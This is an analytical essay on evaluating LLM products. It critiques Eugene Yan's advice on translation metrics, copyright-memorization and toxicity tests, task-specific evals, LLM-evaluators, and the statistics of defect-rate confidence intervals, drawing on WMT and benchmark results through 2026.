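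Yan argues for chrF partly on the grounds that BLEURT and COMET need training for each language pair. This argument is weaker than it looks. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WMT organizers ran a single COMET model on 14 language pairs in 2025. A learned metric may well be less reliable in a language with few ratings in its training data, but a team doesn't have to train a new one.

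### The rankings since 2024

The next WMT round supported Yan. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, compared metrics on translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. COMET and BLEURT shared third place, COMETKiwi came fifth, chrF eighth and BLEU ninth. Then the order changed:

| Metric | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
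| Best prompted LLM | 0.711 | 0.698 | 0.830 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.736 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.686 | – | – |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
| chrF | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| BLEU (spBLEU in 2026) | 0.589 | 0.657 | 0.725 |

Each figure averages how well a metric agrees with people on which of two translation systems is better overall and on how good individual passages are. The figures are comparable only within a year, because the languages, texts and formulas changed from year to year. The 2026 figures come from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team that reproduces part of the official results. It gives spBLEU, which splits words into smaller pieces before matching, instead of plain BLEU.

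In 2025 BLEU beat COMET, and chrF came close to the top. BLEURT was no longer among the baselines. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and don't claim to have explained it. They chose harder texts and longer passages, and covered more languages, with translations of more varied quality. They also used chrF to decide which texts people would rate, keeping the half on which the systems' translations differed most, and that may have helped chrF a little.

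Another likely cause is that some translation systems had been tuned to raise their metric scores. To examine this, the organizers repeated the comparison on a selection of systems. COMET's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of BLEU and chrF hardly changed. A team that tunes its translator to raise COMET scores therefore needs another metric to check whether the translations improved.

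COMETKiwi did much worse, scoring 0.526 for agreement with people on which system was better. The organizers' control, which takes only the source text as input and so cannot tell one translation from another, scored 0.509. On the two language pairs without references, the situation COMETKiwi was made for, its overall score was 0.501, against 0.611 for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt.

In 2025, LLM judges were weak at scoring individual passages, which matters for an application that has to accept or reject each translation. GPT-4.1 had the highest score for picking the better system (0.849), but on individual passages it scored 0.489, below BLEU's 0.543, and Claude 4 scored 0.352. The problem had largely gone by 2026, when Gemini 3.6 Flash, working without references, scored 0.736 on individual passages, ahead of COMET (0.610), chrF (0.601) and COMETKiwi (0.426). Some of that improvement may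 come from a new formula for passage-level agreement, but every metric in the 2026 table was scored with the same formula.

Human scores are inconsistent too. The Tencent team asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between English and Chinese. Their scores for the same translation typically varied by about 16 points out of 100. On average, an annotator agreed with the experts' final choice between two translations only 54.7 percent of the time. Tencent's LLM judge agreed 59.9 percent of the time, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores, which should have favored the annotators.

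### Translation metrics as classifiers

Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, ran a test missing from Yan's post. They measured how well COMETKiwi separates passages with errors from passages without, in translations from English to German. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.715 to 0.808 across three sets of results, each with a margin of error of at least 0.05. An ROC-AUC of 0.75 means that, three times out of four, a passage with errors scores worse than an error-free one. That is useful for deciding what a human should check first, but too weak to block translations automatically.

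Later in the year Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, used the same method to choose an LLM judge for WMT. They discarded any prompt that failed to beat COMETKiwi and a newer related metric, xCOMET, and chose GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They also encountered the problem that Yan's histograms are meant to reveal. Two of their candidate systems had similar ROC curves, but one lost accuracy much faster as the threshold moved away from its best value. Because they couldn't know which threshold would suit the new data, they looked for a system that stayed close to its peak accuracy over a wide range of thresholds, even if that peak was slightly lower.

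WMT has moved closer to Yan's approach. WMT26 (2026) included a task in which entrants label each passage as error-free or not, much like the pass/fail labels Yan wants for summaries.

chrF has held up best of Yan's four choices, which is surprising because it is the simplest. It takes almost no compute and is a reasonable check wherever references exist. COMET is still respectable, but it no longer reliably beats word-overlap metrics. COMETKiwi is hard to recommend now that general-purpose LLMs do the same job much better, unless they are too expensive or slow. BLEURT's position is unclear because the 2025 organizers didn't run it. BLEU no longer ranks last, which makes Yan's argument against it much weaker, but chrF has beaten it each time and is just as easy to run.

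### Copied text

A language model sometimes reproduces passages from its training data, which may include copyrighted books and code. To measure this, Yan borrows a test from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large benchmark suite. HELM took text from 1,000 randomly chosen books, 20 bestsellers, and 2,000 functions in the Linux kernel's source code. It gave each model the beginning of a passage and compared the model's continuation with the original.

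Yan describes the measure of exact copying as the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the prompt. "Exact" is a loose name, because a subsequence keeps the order of the words but may skip some. If the original reads "the old clock struck nine at dawn" and the model writes "the old clock rang nine at dawn", the longest common subsequence has six words, though the longest unbroken match has only three. For near-exact copying, HELM uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. In this example, the distance is one word. HELM also reports edit similarity, which rises as the texts get closer.

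Dividing by the prompt's length makes the score hard to interpret. A model that copies 100 words scores 2.0 after a 50-word prompt and 0.4 after a 250-word one, though it copied the same amount. A team that wants to limit copying would do better to record the length of the copied passage.

HELM found that copying was rare. Most models had an overlap score below 0.1, and usually there was no copying at all. But a few models reproduced long stretches of the Harry Potter books or of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by Dr. Seuss. Averages can hide such cases. If 990 of 1,000 prompts produce no overlap and the other ten each score 5.0, the average is only 0.05. Those ten are the ones that matter for copyright, so the worst cases need reporting alongside the average.

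Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern, with a far more extreme exception. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, they measured how much 14 models had memorized from 200 books. Most models had not memorized most of the books, either whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, almost all of which it could reproduce word for word. The researchers think their findings matter for copyright lawsuits but don't clearly favor either side.

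A sample of short continuations, like HELM's, could easily miss this. It can show that a model copies, but finding no copying is weak evidence about books outside the sample, because memorization varies enormously from one book to the next. Yan's advice to test with popular books and code therefore makes sense, since HELM's exceptions involved such works. Yan also warns against relying on famous opening lines, which are all over the internet and can be completed by almost any model.

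### Toxicity

Yan defines toxicity as the share of a model's outputs that a classifier marks as harmful, offensive or inappropriate. HELM used the Perspective API, a free service from Google's incubator Jigsaw, and counted an output as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. Jigsaw built Perspective to help websites moderate comments. By 2023 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to check their models' output and clean up training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

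On ordinary tasks such as summarization and question answering, HELM found very little toxicity in most models. Given prompts designed to provoke toxicity, several models produced it at least 10 percent of the time. The prompts came from two datasets. RealToxicityPrompts contains the beginnings of sentences from web pages, sorted into four bands by their Perspective scores. BOLD contains the first six to nine words of Wikipedia articles that mention a profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. Yan calls both sets adversarial in the post's closing list, but elsewhere describes BOLD's prompts as more neutral in tone. A toxic continuation of an ordinary opening such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the ..." is more worrying than one that follows an insult.

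Yan's own method for checking metrics raises doubts about the Perspective scores. In an invented batch of 10,000 ordinary outputs, 10 of them toxic, a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.01 would flag 8 toxic outputs and about 100 harmless ones. The measured toxicity rate would be about 1.1 percent, when the true rate is 0.1 percent. Two models could score differently on such a test only because one discusses violence or religion more often. Yan adopts the 0.5 cutoff from HELM without giving Perspective's precision or recall on LLM output.

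Using Perspective to grade answers to RealToxicityPrompts creates another problem, because Perspective also sorted the prompts by toxicity. Kinds of abuse that it tends to miss may therefore be rare among the prompts rated most toxic and also go undetected in the outputs.

Teams that still use Perspective will have to replace it. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who need to move. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. The prompts will still be available, but nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new models, as HELM did. A substitute classifier will need its own threshold, and its results won't be comparable with the old ones.

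Yan's opening complaint about off-the-shelf evals also applies to RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD. The post has no evidence that a model's score on either predicts how often a real product will offend someone. Yan says from experience that recent models are good at staying harmless, which suggests that most would now pass and that the test would barely separate them. Yan dropped fluency from the summary evals because failures were so rare, but keeping toxicity is still reasonable because one slur in a customer's inbox does more damage than one grammatical mistake. However, that doesn't justify using these particular prompts.

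A shop that summarizes reviews, for example, needs to know whether abuse in angry reviews ends up in the summaries. Yan's measure is the share of toxic outputs on ordinary and on provocative prompts. It works well here if the shop draws both sets of prompts from its own reviews, since its users don't ask it to finish half-sentences from Wikipedia, and if people check a sample of both the outputs the classifier flags and those it lets through.

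## Why test your own product, and how good is good enough?

*Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* mainly advises scoring the task that users depend on, as a shop does when it checks its own review summaries for toxicity. When OpenAI was retiring the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Voiceflow used, Voiceflow found a 10 percent drop with its own intent test (Yan doesn't make clear whether that means ten points or a tenth of the old score). A team without a test might have assumed that the replacement was at least as good.

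Yan's complaint covers off-the-shelf evals in general. In *AI Evals*, a guide based on their course for engineers and product managers, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar extend it to the benchmarks that model developers publish with each release. Their example is an agent that cancels orders, which has to pick the right order and wait until the cancellation has gone through before telling the customer. You can learn little about either ability from a high score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

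They also reject ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, except as a way to find outputs worth reading. Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, lists generic metrics as the first pitfall and unverified LLM judges as the second. Yan's 2024 post thanks both of them for commenting on drafts or listening to his rants about evals, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

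### What leaderboards miss

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that a score is good evidence of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4 percent offered some evidence of validity.

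One of the review's examples shows how a respectable source can mislead. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately on average. The review covers how researchers design benchmarks, but doesn't test whether the scores predict performance in a product.

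Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested that more directly. It gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and planning research, and grades the results against the standard it sets for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the two were also close on Epoch's index of benchmark results, at 164 and 166.

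Epoch then tested their successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that top the index, met the employee standard. The tasks come from one research group, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work. Still, a team choosing a model for this kind of work could not have learned from the index that even the top-ranked models would fall short of the standard.

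Even on a more realistic benchmark, the ranking depends on which tasks are included. GDPx, a benchmark from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. A shop that summarizes reviews can't tell from this ranking which model would summarize them best.

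General benchmarks serve a different purpose from product tests. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, credits them with driving progress through open competition on a shared test set. Jason Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, calls evals incentives for researchers and argues that a team leader's key job is to choose which one to optimize. Wei, who created a mathematics benchmark while at Google, wants an eval to have at least 1,000 examples, a single headline number and a result whose importance anyone can grasp.

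Those requirements suit a field that needs to compare many models, but they are too demanding for a team that wants to know why its summaries got worse. Wei also says researchers stopped measuring summarization and translation because models got good at them faster than anyone could develop good evals. Both tasks are central to Yan's post, and teams that ship summaries have even more reason to write their own tests if researchers no longer measure summarization.

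Leaderboards are still useful for shortlisting models. Husain and Shankar recommend them for finding a promising model to start with, and few teams could run a product eval on every model available. Yan returned to public benchmarks in mid-2026 with *Lessons from 12 Evals*, a post about how people build benchmarks, the bugs in them and what should change.

### Which outputs should people label?

Yan's 2024 post calls human evaluation the gold standard for complex tasks, at least for the time being, and notes that most automated evals depend on human labels anyway. Once a team has a first set of labels, Yan recommends active learning, which means using the detector's own scores to decide what people should label next:

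- To raise precision, label outputs that the detector scores as very likely defective, and look for false alarms.
- To raise recall, label outputs that it scores as very unlikely to be defective, and look for defects it missed.
- To raise confidence, label outputs that it is unsure about, for example those scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, and use them for fine-tuning.

Looking for missed defects takes the most time. The invented detector from earlier catches 160 of 200 defects in 10,000 outputs. It passes 9,350 outputs, of which 40 are defective, so a person would have to read about 230 to find one. Starting with the lowest scores would probably take even longer if the detector is any good, because those outputs are the least likely to be defective. It is better to start with outputs just below the threshold.

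Choosing outputs this way also makes the sample unrepresentative, because defects will be much more common among suspicious outputs than in the product as a whole. Husain and Shankar recommend including some random outputs in every batch, because a classifier tends to miss new kinds of failure. A team can use the random outputs to estimate the product's defect rate and the rest to improve the classifier.

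Husain and Shankar also start a step earlier than Yan, whose procedure assumes that the team already has criteria such as faithfulness or relevance. They want someone who knows the users to read about 100 outputs first, write down whatever looks wrong and group the notes into types of failure. They warn that people's idea of a good answer changes as they read. A support agent might follow the refund policy perfectly and still infuriate customers, and checking answers against the policy wouldn't reveal that. Reading outputs before choosing criteria seems better for a new product, although a team whose summaries have to match their sources can safely start labeling faithfulness right away.

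### Matching the bar to the risk

Yan argues that the required score should depend on a product's risk, and that not every product needs to be near-perfect. He wants a high bar for a medical or financial chatbot that talks to customers, and a lower one for internal jobs such as sorting products or summarizing documents. Letting users type anything also raises the risk. For most products, he recommends releasing something modest but good and improving it, because a company that waits for zero risk may lose to competitors that release sooner.

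The split between internal and external use is a rough guide at best. An internal summary used to decide whether a customer gets a loan can do more harm than a clumsy reply from a public chatbot. Husain and Shankar suggest reporting one pass rate for failures serious enough to block a release and another for failures the team can tolerate, which allows different standards within one product.

Yan says that 5 to 10 percent of outputs are typically inconsistent or irrelevant, even with good prompts and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies the model with relevant documents, and that getting below 2 percent may be prohibitively hard. He cites no source for either figure, offering the first as "a data point" and saying he learned the second from LLM providers. The 5 to 10 percent range also combines two different defects, and both figures date from March 2024, so they are a poor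 guide to the models of late 2026. A team that needs a current figure should measure its own product on a random sample.

Yan uses these rates to argue for guardrails, and his own results show how much one can achieve. His fine-tuned inference model caught half of the inconsistent summaries and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the good ones. In a product where 5 percent of summaries are inconsistent, blocking everything it flags would have these effects:

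| | Per 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent summaries blocked | 250 |
| Good summaries blocked | 475 |
| Inconsistent summaries that reach users | 250 |
| Defect rate among summaries that reach users | 2.7 percent |

The guardrail nearly halves the defect rate users see, but about two of every three summaries it blocks are good. That may be acceptable if the shop can leave a summary off the page, but it is less acceptable in a chatbot, where every blocked answer leaves a customer waiting.

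### From inference models to LLM-evaluators

In 2024 Yan preferred a fine-tuned inference model to a prompted LLM judge for checking consistency. Over several posts, Yan moved toward prompted judges, which Yan calls LLM-evaluators. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators*, from August 2024, covered their uses and the criticisms of them. Later that year Yan built AlignEval, an app in which people label data, write an LLM-evaluator and optimize it against their labels. By November 2025 the procedure in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* relied on LLM-evaluators.

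In spring 2025, *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* argued that an LLM judge is useless without a sound process around it. Yan told newsletter subscribers at the time that evals are a discipline that teams must keep up after the initial build. A June 2025 post on answering questions about long documents included advice on building LLM-evaluators for that task.

In the November post, Yan doesn't mention inference models or explain the change. One likely reason is that LLMs had become much better at spotting inconsistencies than the 2023 models he cited. Another is convenience, since a new criterion needs only a new prompt and enough labels to check it, while Yan thought an inference model needed a few hundred labeled examples to catch even obvious errors. Human labels were therefore used mainly to test the detector rather than to train it. Yan still emphasized pass/fail decisions, recall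 and active learning.

The spring 2025 post also recommended eval-driven development, in which a team writes its evals before building a feature. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can predict all the ways an LLM will fail, and teams end up testing for errors they only imagined. They make an exception for firm rules that a team knows in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor.

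### The 2025 procedure

Yan divides the work into three steps:

1. Label a small dataset of real inputs and outputs. A spreadsheet is enough.
2. Write a prompt for each LLM-evaluator and adjust it until its verdicts match the labels.
3. Combine the evaluators into a harness, a program that runs them all and collects the results, and run it after every change to the product.

For subjective criteria, such as which of two summaries is more concise, Yan replaces pass/fail labels with win/lose/tie comparisons. People struggle to apply a five-point scale consistently because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is so slight. Managers sometimes ask for such scales so that they can move the pass mark later, but Yan says none has ever done so. Husain and Shankar agree, and add that ratings need larger samples to detect a difference. That last claim is doubtful because reducing a scale to two categories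 usually discards information, so pass/fail labels should need more samples unless the ratings are very noisy.

To reach his target of 50 to 100 failures in 200 or more samples, Yan runs smaller, weaker models on the same inputs, since these fail in natural ways, such as losing track of a long document. He distrusts the popular alternative of asking a strong model to write defective outputs, because the defects tend to be either too obvious or too subtle. But a weak model's mistakes may differ from those of the model in the product, so failures from the live product should replace them as they come in.

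Each evaluator judges one criterion. Yan has never seen a single prompt judge five or ten criteria well at once, and when such a prompt misjudges an output, it is hard to tell which criterion caused the error. An output passes only if it passes every evaluator, so false alarms add up. If five evaluators each wrongly flag 5 percent of good outputs, and do so independently, together they will flag about 23 percent of good outputs.

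An LLM comparing two outputs may favor whichever comes first. Yan runs each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time, and records a tie if the verdict flips. But an evaluator that always chose the first output would produce only ties, the same result as if the two versions of the product were equally good. A team that sees many ties should read a few of the tied outputs before concluding that a change made no difference.

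Yan uses 75 percent of the labels to adjust the evaluator's prompt and holds back 25 percent as a test set, to check that the evaluator works on outputs it wasn't tuned on. With 200 samples, the test set has only 50, of which perhaps 12 to 25 are failures. If an evaluator catches 20 of 25 failures, its measured recall is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 91 percent. Husain and Shankar hold back 40 to 45 percent, ideally with 30 to 50 failures. Catching 40 of 50 narrows the interval to about 67 to 89 percent, which is still wide.

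Yan calls a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 between an evaluator and human annotators substantial agreement, but on the usual scale that is only moderate, and substantial agreement starts just above 0.6. He accepts the lower standard because he often sees a kappa of just 0.2 to 0.3 between human annotators, who can miss half the defects when they are tired. He counts an evaluator as a success if it beats them on recall and consistency.

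That comparison needs better labels than those annotators produce. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are defective and the labels record only 50 of them. A perfect evaluator would flag all 100, but its precision would appear to be only 50 percent. Husain and Shankar would have most companies let one subject expert decide what counts as a failure. When several people label outputs, they should work independently, discuss their disagreements, clarify the rules and relabel the affected outputs. Yan's post doesn't include a step for resolving disagreements, which a team with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.3 clearly needs.

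Once the evaluation harness can read the product's output directly, testing a new model takes a one-line configuration change and about as long as a lunch break. Yan describes a team that spent about four weeks building its evals while managers worried about the delay. The team then ran dozens of experiments in two weeks and a few hundred more over the following months. Yan doesn't compare it with a team that skipped the work, but people probably couldn't have labeled the results of hundreds of experiments by hand.

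*We iterate on models we can iterate on evals too*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that teams put off automated evals because they expect to need 100 or 1,000 examples, and suggests starting with about five. Five examples can reveal a broken prompt but are too few to show that a defect rate is below 5 percent.

### Is 3 percent safely below 5 percent?

Yan gives the example of a product that must have a defect rate below 5 percent. If 3 percent of 200 samples are defective, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.6 to 5.4 percent, so the product hasn't clearly met the requirement. If 3 percent of 400 samples are defective, the upper limit falls to 4.7 percent, and Yan concludes that the product has met it.

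Yan's intervals match the textbook approximation, in which *p* is the observed defect rate and *n* the number of samples:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This works badly when defects are rare, because it estimates the random error from the observed rate. If the true rate is 5 percent, the error is larger than it would be at 3 percent. The Wilson interval corrects for this:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

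| Samples | Defects | Yan's interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 0.6 to 5.4 percent | 1.4 to 6.4 percent |
| 400 | 12 | 1.3 to 4.7 percent | 1.7 to 5.2 percent |
| 500 | 15 | 1.5 to 4.5 percent | 1.8 to 4.9 percent |

By Yan's standard, 400 samples are not quite enough, and the team needs about 460. A less strict standard would let it stop at 400. A 95 percent interval leaves a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end, but this team only cares whether the rate is too high. If it puts the whole 5 percent at the upper end, the upper limit for 400 samples is about 4.75 percent. The team should choose its standard before it sees the results.

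Running many experiments makes a lucky result much more likely. Suppose a team tries 20 configurations that all have a true defect rate of 5 percent, each on 200 fresh samples. The chance that at least one shows a defect rate of 3 percent or less is about 93 percent. Before releasing the best-scoring configuration, the team should test it again on new samples.

None of these intervals allows for mistakes by the evaluator. One that catches only half the defects and raises no false alarms would report 3 percent when the true rate is 6 percent, and testing more samples would only make the team more confident in the wrong number. With the evaluator's recall and false positive rate (FPR) from the held-out test set, the team can correct the result:

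$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}$$

The correction is only as accurate as those two estimates. In the test set with 25 failures, recall could be anywhere from 61 to 91 percent. With that range and no false alarms, a reported rate of 3 percent could mean a true rate of 3.3 to 4.9 percent, even before accounting for sampling error. Labeling more failures would then help more than running the evaluator on more outputs.
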